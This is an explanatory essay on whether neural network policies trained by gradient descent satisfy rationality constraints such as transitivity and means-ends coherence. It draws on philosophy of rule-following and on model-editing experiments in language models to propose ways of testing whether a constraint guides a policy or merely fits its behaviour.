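# Implicit Rationality in Trained AI Policies and How to Test for It

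## What would it mean for a trained policy to satisfy a rationality constraint?

A system is implicitly rational to the extent that its behaviour fits a rule of rational choice or belief that nobody wrote into it. The question arises in AI because engineers no longer program most of what an AI system does. They choose a network design, training data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well by that measure. The resulting system may choose consistently among options, assign probabilities that are consistent with each other and take the steps its goals require. It may also do these things only in cases close to its training data, or not at all. Philosophers and economists developed the conditions for such consistency mostly with people in mind, so applying them to a neural network takes care.

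### What a policy is and how training shapes it

A policy is a function from what a system observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. A chess program's policy takes a board position and returns a move. A language model's policy takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write this as $\pi:\mathcal{H}\times\mathcal{O}\to\Delta(\mathcal{A})$. Given the history of earlier observations and actions ($\mathcal{H}$) and the newest observation ($\mathcal{O}$), the policy returns a probability distribution over the available actions ($\Delta(\mathcal{A})$). The definition doesn't specify how the system gets from observation to action, so a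 policy can be a table with one row per situation or a program that searches thousands of moves ahead.

In a neural network, the function depends on the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step, a program computes a gradient, which shows how quickly some measured quantity would rise or fall as each weight increased. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves that quantity.

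For large language models the quantity is at first the accuracy of next-word prediction. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the example "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a trained model continues with "Paris". If the training text goes on that way, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{Paris}\mid\text{The Eiffel Tower is in}),$$

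where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ is a small step size. The step makes "Paris" more probable after those words, and the other continuations, taken together, less probable.

Training by reward works without a text to match. The policy produces an action, or a whole response, and a scoring procedure returns a number, the reward. In the simplest method the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid o),$$

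where $R$ is the reward for doing $a$ after observing $o$, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward of comparable attempts. Actions that score above the baseline become more probable and actions that score below it less so.

Current language models go through both kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three methods that developers apply after the initial training on text. Instruction fine-tuning is more next-token prediction, on examples of good answers, so it adjusts the model token by token. The other two methods score the response as a whole. In preference fine-tuning, the score usually comes from a second model that developers have fitted to human judgements of which response is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had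 only the initial training, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with unrelated web-style text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had the later training as well, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Neither update formula contains a term for transitivity, for consistency of belief or for taking the means to an end. Rewards are numbers, which are transitively ordered, but only the training program uses them, and the finished policy runs without them. The engineers of Cyc, an expert system, wrote down a large base of facts and rules for the program to look up. In a neural network, by contrast, as Budding explains, the weights determine how the network processes an input, and individual weights generally do not correspond to individual rules. A language model's training text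 does include decision theory textbooks, and the model can recite the transitivity axiom on request, but this does not show that it consults the axiom when choosing between two options.

### Constraints on preferences, beliefs and plans

A rationality constraint is a condition on how choices, preferences, beliefs and intentions must fit together, whatever their content. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* contrasts this kind of rationality with responsiveness to reasons. Betting one's life savings on a horse race is unreasonable because of the facts about horse races, even if the gambler's attitudes are consistent with one another. Someone who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate has inconsistent beliefs. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist can agree that the two beliefs conflict while disagreeing about which one to give up.

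This makes structural constraints convenient for testing machines, since a tester can apply them without first deciding what the machine should value. It also limits what passing shows, because an agent with terrible aims can still have coherent attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who intends to set off a nuclear war, knows which button he must press, and intends to press it.

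The best-known constraints on preferences are the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The axioms apply to sure outcomes and to lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. Below, $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$ by the agent's own preferences, $A \sim B$ means that the agent is indifferent between them, and $pA+(1-p)C$ is a lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The examples are adapted from Bowling and colleagues.

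- Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. Between an apple and a banana, the agent prefers one or is equally happy with either.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. An agent that ranks apples above bananas and bananas above chocolate also ranks apples above chocolate.
- Independence: $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA+(1-p)C \succsim pB+(1-p)C$, for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana keeps that preference when each comes only if a coin lands heads, with chocolate on tails in both cases.
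- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then for some $p$, $pA+(1-p)C \sim B$. Some weighted coin that pays an apple or chocolate is exactly as good as a sure banana.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if a utility function represents them. This function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and the number for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its outcomes. The continuity axiom lets us find these numbers. If the apple has utility 1 and the chocolate has utility 0, and the agent is indifferent between a sure banana and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the apple and a 0.3 chance of the chocolate, then the banana's utility is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and unit of a temperature scale, but once it is made, the preferences determine every other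 utility.

Not everyone accepts the axioms as a standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, though it notes that alignment researchers have traditionally expected sufficiently advanced AI systems to do so. It also argues that engineers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but can't be represented by a utility function. Completeness is an obvious axiom to question, because an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them, and that may be the right attitude to, say, justice and mercy. Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without completeness in 1962. A policy with gaps in its preferences is therefore easier to defend as rational than one with cyclic preferences, so it is useful for a test to distinguish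 them.

A tester has to infer a policy's preferences from its choices. Most policies return probabilities, and one natural convention is to say that a policy prefers $A$ to $B$ if it picks $A$ over $B$ more than half the time. Under that convention, a policy that picks apples over bananas, bananas over chocolate, and chocolate over apples, each 60% of the time, violates transitivity. The same policy could satisfy transitivity under a different convention.

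The simplest constraint on beliefs is logical consistency, which rules out believing a set of propositions that cannot all be true, such as a proposition and its negation. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Other constraints concern probability. One violation, from *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), is believing that the probability of rain is 90% and the probability of no rain is 60%. A similar constraint applies to credences, which measure how strongly someone believes a proposition. Someone with a credence of $x$ in a proposition must have a credence of $1-x$ in its negation.

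The last step of a language model's computation rescales the next-token probabilities so that they sum to one, but this doesn't guarantee that the model assigns coherent probabilities to propositions. The probability of "yes" after "Will it rain tomorrow?" and the probability of "yes" after "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" come from separate runs of the network. The rescaling happens within each run, so it doesn't make these two probabilities sum to one.

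An agent can also satisfy probabilistic constraints while violating logical ones. In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake somewhere. Her beliefs are inconsistent, though arguably not irrational. Suppose the book makes 200 claims, she has a credence of 99% in each, and she treats the errors as independent. Her credence that all 200 are true should then be $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. These credences are coherent even though her full beliefs contradict one another, so calling an agent incoherent means little without naming the constraint it violates.

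Means-ends coherence connects beliefs with intentions. A person violates it if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend the means. For example, she might intend to shop for groceries today and believe that she must get on her bike now to do it, but not intend to get on the bike. She can restore coherence by intending to get on the bike, giving up her plan to shop, or revising the belief.

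The definition counts fewer cases as violations than it might seem to, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. A man who intends to go to Alaska but not to fly there is coherent if he can go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth, and knows that this will hurt, need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to file the final paperwork, as long as she trusts that she will intend it when the time comes. Since the definition permits all of these cases, violations may be rare.

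Suppose an agent was rewarded in training for leaving a maze, and a tester sees it walk past the key to a locked exit. This is means-ends incoherence only if the agent has leaving as its end, takes the key to be necessary, and still does not intend to fetch it. An agent that never acquired that end, or that treats the door as open, would walk past the key in the same way.

### Fitting a rule and being subject to it

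A policy can satisfy any of these constraints in more than one way. Budding takes three cases from the philosopher Martin Davies. Mere conformity means that the behaviour matches the rule, whatever produces it. For example, a table conforms to transitivity if it lists apple over banana, banana over chocolate and apple over chocolate in three unconnected rows. Tacit knowledge means that the system stores no statement of the rule but has an internal causal structure that matches the rule and produces the conforming behaviour. A system that derives every choice from a single internal score for each option would be a candidate. Explicit representation means that the system stores a statement of the rule and consults it when it acts, as Cyc does with the entries in its knowledge base.

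The word "rational" is also ambiguous. In what Hofweber and colleagues call the deflationary sense, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, so a chess program that plays well qualifies. In the representational sense, a system is rational only if its behaviour arises in the proper way from internal states, such as beliefs, that represent the world. A system that succeeded by manipulating meaningless symbols could work very well and still not be rational in this second sense. Hofweber and colleagues think this distinction matters a good deal for safety. People explain and predict one another by appeal to beliefs and desires, and that method would fail on a system whose competence had some other source.

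They also distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates a norm of consistency that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. Whether a language model is more like the person or the toaster depends partly on whether it has beliefs, which is disputed.

A tester can check whether a policy chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A without first settling whether the policy is the sort of thing that ought to avoid such cycles. Constraints on beliefs and intentions are harder to apply because they refer to states the system may lack. The tester has to choose a measurable substitute, such as the probability of answering "yes" for a belief or a persistent tendency to head for one place for an intention. The validity of the result depends on how well the substitute represents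 that state.

We still have to ask whether a given trained policy satisfies the constraints, in new situations as well as tested ones, and why it satisfies them where it does. It may have learned separate responses that happen to agree, it may have an internal structure that generates the pattern, or it may consult a stated rule.

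## Can a system obey a norm that it does not represent?

A system can obey a norm that it does not represent. If it had to consult a stated rule before every step, it would never take one, because consulting a rule is itself a step. Any system that applies rules must therefore conform to some that it does not state. This argument is old and fairly secure. It is harder to say which unstated rule a system obeys, because any finite record of behaviour fits many rules.

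### The regress of rules

The argument goes back to Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue of 1895. The two characters discuss a small piece of Euclid:

- A: Two things that both equal a third thing equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle both equal a third thing.
- Z: Those two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles gets it to accept another premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still does not accept Z, so Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand such steps, and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

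Another premise won't help the Tortoise, because he fails to move from premises to a conclusion. Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, extended the point from logic to intelligent action generally. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim at the right moment, or doesn't see that it applies, or doesn't see how to apply it. For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference is being able to perform an operation. People show this knowledge by drawing valid inferences and catching fallacies, and they can do so without ever having heard the rule stated.

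Similarly, a language model that writes out the transitivity axiom before choosing between two products still has to compute the choice from text that now includes the axiom. Adding "now apply the axiom" would give the model more text to process, but it would still have to compute the choice from that text.

Ulf Hlobil, in *Intrinsic Responsibility for Rule-Following*, states the regress as four claims that cannot all be true:

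1. Anyone who follows a rule applies it to the case at hand.
2. Applying a rule to a case is itself an instance of following a rule.
3. Following a rule and applying it are always distinct instances of rule-following, however long the chain of applications.
4. It is possible to follow a rule without going through infinitely many instances of rule-following.

Suppose, as claim 4 allows, that someone follows a rule and does only finitely many things. By claim 1, she applies the rule. By claim 2, she follows a rule in applying it, so by claim 1 she applies that rule too, and so on. Claim 3 prevents the chain from looping back. She must therefore follow rules infinitely many times, which contradicts the assumption.

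We have to give up at least one claim. Kant gave up claim 2. He held that applying a rule takes judgement, a capacity that people improve with practice and cannot get from further rules. Giving up claim 2 is also the natural choice for a neural network, which performs a finite number of multiplications and additions for each output without looking up a rule for multiplying. Hlobil considers giving up claim 1 instead, but argues that we would then struggle to distinguish following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it.

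Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a similar conclusion by thinking about interpretation. A written instruction can be interpreted in more than one way, and so can a second instruction that explains how to interpret the first. *Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019) explains that Wittgenstein concluded that people follow some rules "blindly", with no formulation in mind. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg 2023) gives the example of instructions that involve a screwdriver, which are useful only to someone who knows what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If that skill also required instructions, the series would never end.

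The regress shows that some conformity to rules is unrepresented, but it doesn't show which. A system could store the transitivity axiom and consult it before every choice, as long as it didn't need a further rule to do so. The argument also doesn't rule out rules stored in a network's weights. Ryle was attacking the idea that an intelligent act needs an accompanying act of considering a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns against recasting this as an argument about hidden mental states, because framing the dispute in terms of mental representations begs the question against him. He did dismiss talk of "implicit" knowledge of rules as an evasion, because someone could have such knowledge and still act foolishly. That is a good reason to doubt that stored rules are sufficient for intelligent action, but it isn't evidence about whether a given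 system has them.

### The same behaviour fits many rules

If a system can obey an unstated rule, we need some way to tell which rule it is. Saul Kripke argued in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein, that this is much harder than it looks. Take someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke called quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y<57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

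Suppose someone is asked for 68 + 57. She should answer 125 if she has been adding, and 5 if she has been "quadding", which gives the same answers as addition for every sum she has done before. Her past answers therefore don't determine which she was doing. Recalling her instructions doesn't help either, because if she learned to add by counting, a sceptic can ask whether she learned to count or to "quount", a similar variant of counting.

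A tester faces this problem too. Suppose a model's choices among 20 products contain no cycle in any of the 1,140 possible triples. Those choices fit transitivity, but they also fit the rule "be transitive among these 20 products and choose in cycles otherwise". The tester can try more products. There is also a fact about what the model would do in untested cases, because a network with fixed weights and a fixed sampling method has a definite probability for every response to every input it can accept.

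Kripke denied that a person's dispositions are enough to determine which rule she follows. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, reports his two main reasons. First, people are disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic, but if the rule a person follows is just whatever she is disposed to do, she can never get it wrong. Second, addition applies to numbers too large for anyone to grasp. Kripke also imagined someone who means nothing by "\*" and answers questions such as "what is 3 \* 4?" at random. If determinism is true, there is a definite answer he would give to each question, but none of his answers is right or wrong.

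Even a complete description of a model's behaviour therefore can't settle whether a model that chooses in a cycle has failed to follow transitivity or succeeded in following some stranger rule. A tester can still assess a policy by the standard of transitivity whether or not the policy follows it, much as we can call someone's behaviour polite when it is polite by luck. But to claim that the policy obeys the norm, we also need to know what singles out this rule from the others that fit its behaviour, and what makes a departure from it an error.

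### Quine on fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, described two Danish schools that teach English with different grammars. The grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding them. According to Quine, a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it, and the rule is part of the cause of the behaviour.

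Quine was criticizing Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers have one particular grammar implicitly in mind. Suppose two equivalent grammars divide the sentence "ABC" differently, one into "AB" and "C", the other into "A" and "BC". Quine asked what evidence could show that speakers tacitly use the first division. Since both grammars allow the same sentences, the evidence has to come from some other disposition, such as a readiness to accept certain transformations of the sentence and reject others. Quine thought Chomsky's followers had not said clearly enough what this evidence would be. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers believe Chomsky answered the criticism adequately, though King disagrees.

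By this standard, a game-playing network can fit rules but cannot be guided by them, because it cannot state them. A language model that recites the transitivity axiom meets only half of the standard. Requiring a system to state the rule seems too strict for machines. It would exclude a game-playing network with perfectly consistent preferences from the start, but not a language model that had learned the axiom from a textbook. Davies's category of tacit knowledge covers the case Quine distrusted, in which a rule guides a system that cannot state it.

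His demand for further evidence is more useful. A system that stores its three food preferences as separate entries can make the same choices as one that stores a single score for each food. If both are retrained to pick chocolate over apples, the first can change that one entry and keep the rest, which leaves it choosing apples over bananas, bananas over chocolate and chocolate over apples. The second can comply only by changing its scores, and no set of scores produces that cycle, so at least one of its other choices must also change.

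### Dennett's chess program

Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example of a machine that seems to follow a rule it doesn't contain. A designer of chess programs told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no statement like it. Dennett considered such descriptions legitimate. Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that they are common and useful but asks what they describe, and finds several possibilities.

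The program might move its queen early because of the order in which it evaluates its options. Suppose it checks the least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move for the others. If it accepts only aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon. The cause might instead lie partly in the opponents. The program might use weak tactics for controlling the centre, which good players exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that list turns and use a parked car as a landmark. They lead to the house without containing its address, and they stop working if the car moves.

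The program might also contain the instruction to deploy the queen early and execute it. Cummins denies that the program would then believe it should do so. It would have the rule only in the sense that a rubber band has the rule of stretching when pulled. The program represents the positions of the pieces and can use them in reasoning, but it can't use the instruction as a premise or revise it in light of evidence.

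Suppose a shopping agent prefers cheaper goods and never chooses in a cycle over thousands of purchases. It might compare prices, or it might always click on the first result on a site that sorts by price. In the second case, its consistency depends on the site and could disappear on one that sorts by popularity. A tester who sees only the purchases would call the agent's preferences transitive in both cases.

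The comparison between neural networks and chess programs is weakest on the distinction between executing a rule and representing one. Cummins could draw this distinction because a conventional program has separate instructions and data. In a neural network, no line of code or single weight obviously corresponds to the rule "choose transitively". We can still test how far the behaviour depends on the surroundings by changing them.

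We could know the mechanism and still not know whether early queen moves are mistakes. Wilfrid Sellars and Ruth Millikan looked for a standard of correctness in the history that produced the behaviour.

### Norms from selection

Sellars held that a pattern can govern behaviour without any intention to produce the pattern. In a passage quoted in David Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Sellars defined pattern-governed behaviour by its causes. The propensity to behave in line with the pattern has been "selectively reinforced", and the propensity to depart from it "selectively extinguished".

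This nearly describes training by reward. But the reward usually goes to one response at a time, and transitivity is a relation among at least three choices, so no single choice can violate it. A training program that compared a model's answers across prompts and penalised cycles would fit Sellars's definition well. A program that scores each answer separately reinforces individual answers, and any pattern among them may be incidental. Kripke's problem also applies, since the finite set of reinforced answers fits many patterns. Gauker (2025) makes a related complaint that Sellars's theory explains meaning by rule-governed moves and transitions without clearly explaining what those are.

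Millikan offers a way to choose among the patterns. She distinguishes merely coinciding with a rule, purposefully following a stated rule, and purposefully conforming to an unstated one. The unstated purposes are biological. Roughly, the purpose of a heart or a reflex is what earlier ones of its kind did that explains why they continued to proliferate. The resulting behaviour need not be innate. A newly hatched chick has to learn which bird is its mother, but it still follows her in accordance with evolutionary design.

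Her main example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts passing females by turning through an angle of

$$\theta - \tfrac{1}{10}\,\omega \pm 180^\circ,$$

where $\theta$ is how far the target's image lies from the centre of his retina, in degrees, and $\omega$ is the image's angular velocity in degrees per second. If the image is 20 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, he turns through $20-10-180=-170$ degrees, or 170 degrees in the opposite direction. It is unlikely that he calculates with an inner statement of this formula. He has a mechanism that spread partly because it produced conformity to the formula and so brought males and females together. He applies the same rule to dried peas and flying blocks of wood.

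This gives Millikan an answer to Kripke. Pelland (2019), in *Grounding Normativity in Biology*, explains it with a "quoverfly" rule, which agrees with the hoverfly rule in all past cases and differs in some future one. The differing part did nothing to help hoverflies reproduce, so the explanation doesn't need it. The selection history also supplies a standard of error, because a damaged hoverfly that turns the wrong way fails to do what the mechanism was selected for.

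A policy trained by reward has a similar history. It has its current weights because earlier versions produced outputs that scored well. If consistent choices helped it score well, consistency could be a norm for it in Millikan's sense, and cyclic choices in an unfamiliar case would be a malfunction. The rule "be transitive except with prices above a million dollars" would not count as its norm if such prices never came up in training.

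But the same reasoning may also rule out a norm of transitivity. Suppose the scoring procedure ranked the options and rewarded the policy for picking the higher-ranked one. The choices would be transitive because the ranking was. We could fully explain the weight changes by the score of each choice, without mentioning transitivity. Transitivity would then be a side effect, as attracting predators is a side effect of a hoverfly's darting about, and the policy would have no norm of transitivity for options that the ranking never covered. If the policy had instead traded in an environment where cyclic choices lost it money, avoiding cycles would itself explain some of the reward.

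The analogy also faces more general doubts. Millikan's purposes depend on mechanisms that proliferate, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights. We could treat each adjusted version as a descendant of the last, but this stretches the biological idea. Martin Kusch objects to biological norms themselves, because nobody introduced them and nobody punishes deviations. Pelland replies that this assumes that every norm requires an authority, which Kusch needs to show. People do set a standard for trained networks and penalise departures from it, but that standard is the reward, which may not include any requirement of consistency.

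### Norms from correction by others

Robert Brandom put the standard in social practice, proposing that some norms are implicit in what people do when they treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. As Salis describes it, this account is meant to avoid both the regress that follows if norms are always stated rules and the excess of candidates that follows if they are only regularities. Brandom imagined early hominids without language who beat a group member with sticks for an improper act. The beating counts as a sanction because of its place in a practice where members both act and assess, each with expectations of the others. Its important effect is the change in what the offender is entitled or committed to do.

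In preference fine-tuning, human raters compare a model's responses, and their verdicts shape what it does later. If the raters regularly mark down answers that contradict each other, they treat contradiction as a mistake, even if their instructions never mention it. On Brandom's view, a norm of consistency could then be implicit in the raters' practice and apply to the model's answers.

However, the raters' assessments reach the model only as changes to its weights. During this training, the model doesn't assess the raters or hold them to any standard. That makes the process reinforcement, and Brandom denied that sanctions are merely reinforcement. A deployed language model comes closer to taking part in assessment, since it can criticise a user's claim or withdraw its own when a user objects. A tester could check whether it withdraws claims more readily after sound objections than after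 unsound ones. The evidence would be imperfect because people also accept mistaken corrections.

Being subject to a norm is also different from following it. Hlobil points out that someone can unknowingly place a bid at an auction, and so incur an obligation, without following the rules of bidding. Similarly, the raters' practice could make a model's contradictions count as mistakes even if the model isn't following any rule against them.

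Anandi Hattiangadi's deeper objection is that if sanctions come down to dispositions to sanction, Brandom has returned to the view that norms are regularities, and Kripke's problem applies to the people doing the assessing. Raters' past verdicts might fit the rule "penalise contradictions" and fit "penalise contradictions that a hurried reader would notice" equally well. Salis defends Brandom by insisting that a sanction changes what participants are entitled to do within the practice, and that we can't describe this change without normative terms. But a training program receives no such change of entitlement, only the verdicts, which fit both rules.

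## What separates a policy guided by a constraint from one that merely fits it?

A constraint guides a policy, rather than merely fitting it, if a shared mechanism inside the policy produces the choices that the constraint covers. Martin Davies proposed a standard of this kind in 1990, with neural networks in mind. Testers can apply it by changing the mechanism and seeing which choices change with it, instead of only collecting more choices.

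### Six fruits and fifteen choices

Suppose a policy chooses between pairs of six fruits, which make 15 pairs. It ranks them apple, banana, cherry, date, fig, grape, from best to worst, and its choices are perfectly transitive. Several designs would produce these choices:

- A table policy stores 15 separate answers, one for each pair. This is mere conformity.
- A score policy stores six numbers, from 6 for the apple down to 1 for the grape, and picks the fruit with the higher number. This is a candidate for tacit knowledge.
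- An axiom policy stores the five comparisons between neighbours in the ranking (apple over banana, banana over cherry and so on) and a statement of the transitivity axiom, which it uses to work out the other ten. This is explicit representation.

No test on the 15 pairs can tell these policies apart. A table filled by coin tosses would be transitive in only 720 of 32,768 cases, about 2%, but a table policy's answers could easily have come from a transitive source.

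Adding a new fruit helps tell the policies apart. A kiwi creates six new pairs, for which the table has no entries. If the table policy answers these at random, it has an 11% chance of staying transitive, because only seven of the 64 possible patterns of answers give the kiwi a place in the ranking. The score policy stays transitive whatever score it gives the kiwi, as long as there is no tie. Now suppose we teach each policy to pick the kiwi over the apple, without changing its choices among the original six fruits. The score policy has to score the kiwi above the apple's 6, so the kiwi beats every other fruit. The axiom policy can deduce the same result. The table policy has learned only one of the six new answers and still has to guess the other five.

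This test can mislead because neural networks often treat similar inputs similarly. A table policy that treated the kiwi like a cherry would reuse its answers for the cherry, and the kiwi would fit into the ranking. Cycles could appear only once a second new fruit also resembled the cherry, because the table has no answers for choices among the cherry and the two new fruits.

Changing a policy's internals is more revealing. If we raise the grape's score from 1 to 7, it beats all five other fruits, so one change alters five choices and still leaves a ranking. Smaller changes alter fewer choices (raising the date from 3 to 4.5 only moves it past the cherry), but no set of scores produces a cycle. If we instead reverse one answer in the table, so that the grape beats the apple, no other choice changes. The policy now picks apple over banana, banana over grape and grape over apple, with similar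 cycles through the cherry, the date and the fig. Reversing an answer leaves a ranking only if the two fruits are neighbours, in which case they swap places. Ten of the 15 possible reversals therefore create a cycle, and a tester who picks one of the other five learns little.

We can distinguish the axiom policy from the score policy by deleting the axiom. The axiom policy would keep its five stored comparisons but lose the ten it derived using the axiom. The score policy has no such statement to delete. If we reversed its comparing step so that the lower score wins, all 15 choices would flip but still form a ranking. For a language model that can recite the axiom, we could run a comparable test by removing that ability and checking whether the model's choices stay transitive.

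### Davies's three conditions

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule: semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure. Semantic description requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. The fruit policies meet this condition if, for example, an input stands for a choice between an apple and a banana and an output stands for picking the apple.

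The main condition is causal systematicity. A rule covers transitions from input to output that share a pattern, and Davies asks whether some component "operates as a causal common factor" behind them all. In the score policy, the apple's score helps cause all five choices that involve the apple, and the comparing step helps cause all 15 choices. In the table policy, each choice has its own cause.

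The table policy's answers have a common cause, since a single look-up procedure reads them all out. But that procedure would also read out a table full of cycles, so it doesn't explain why the answers are transitive. Davies wants a common explanation that corresponds to the pattern. The pattern also has to be the right one. Budding describes an image classifier that labelled horses correctly because every horse picture in its training set carried a watermark. A single mechanism could produce all of those labels without responding to any feature of the horses.

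Syntactic structure concerns how the right inputs reach the common cause. Davies calls a property of an input "syntactic" if it is physical and determines the input's effects. In the score policy, one unit might switch on whenever an apple is on offer and retrieve the apple's score. Without some property like this shared across pairs, the policy might process the apple differently in each one.

Davies denied that connectionist networks, the neural networks of his day, meet this last condition when they represent each word by a pattern of activity across many units. Paul Smolensky had pointed out that such patterns vary with context. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern occurs whenever the input mentions coffee. Different causal processes may then handle the two phrases. Davies concluded that these networks lack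 syntactic structure, and therefore lack causal systematicity and tacit knowledge.

### Budding's reply

Budding keeps Davies's other two conditions and weakens the one on syntactic structure. Her version only requires the network to map inputs with similar meanings to nearby vectors (lists of numbers), so that it can detect their similarity and process them with the same mechanism. The inputs don't have to share an identical property. She argues that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, meet this condition with embeddings, the vectors that represent words.

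A more direct answer to the coffee example is that a standard transformer starts with the same vector for "coffee" in both phrases and mixes in the context in later layers. But synonyms start with different vectors, so Budding still needs the weaker condition for them.

The fruit example shows when it is enough for scores to stay approximately the same across contexts. Suppose a network recomputes each fruit's score in every context, and the scores vary by up to 0.4 either way. Neighbouring fruits are a point apart, so every choice stays the same. If the scores can vary by 0.6, the cherry might score 4.6 next to a banana at 4.4, but 3.4 next to a date at 3.6. The network would then pick cherry over banana, banana over date and date over cherry.

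Nearby vectors also don't guarantee shared processing, because a network can respond very differently to two inputs that are close together. Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that the pathways are the same and relies on indirect evidence from fact-editing experiments.

### What happens when researchers edit a fact

Her main example is 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early large language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer completed sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece until the right answer came back. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. They then changed the weights in one of these layers so that the model placed the tower in Rome.

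The edited layer multiplies an incoming vector $k$, which represents the subject of the sentence, by a matrix of weights $W$. The editor finds an output $m$ that leads the model to the new answer, then changes the weights by some $\Delta$ so that $(W+\Delta)k=m$. The smallest change that achieves this is

$$\Delta=\frac{(m-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k\rVert^{2}}.$$

For any other incoming vector $k'$, the layer's output then shifts by

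$$\Delta k'=\frac{k\cdot k'}{\lVert k\rVert^{2}}\,(m-Wk).$$

If a paraphrase produces nearly the same vector as the original sentence, the fraction is close to 1 and the paraphrase receives nearly the whole edit. A sentence about the Brandenburg Gate receives none of it if its vector is perpendicular to $k$. Published methods refine this formula, partly to avoid changing other facts.

Budding reports that most edits carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. She considers this preliminary evidence that the model's various answers about the tower's location have a common cause, and so that some language models have tacit knowledge.

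The edits may not have reached the original mechanism. Peter Hase and colleagues, whom Budding cites, got similar results by editing layers that the restoring method had not picked out. An edit might also install a new association that overrides the old mechanism, and the edit's spread to paraphrases would then reflect the new association.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods for such shortcuts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, so the edited model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On the dataset that includes this example, Llama edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts and 73.1% of negated ones. Liu and colleagues describe a collapse on all four of their datasets,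 but on one of them the corresponding figures were 65.4% and 4.2%, a large difference in the right direction.

The formula helps explain the failures. Both models process text from left to right, and the edit acts at "Darrieux", before the model reaches "is" or "is not". The incoming vector is the same in both prompts, so the edit has the same immediate effect, and only later processing can take the "not" into account. The edit may not be the only cause of the failures, depending on how often an unedited model outputs "French" after "is not".

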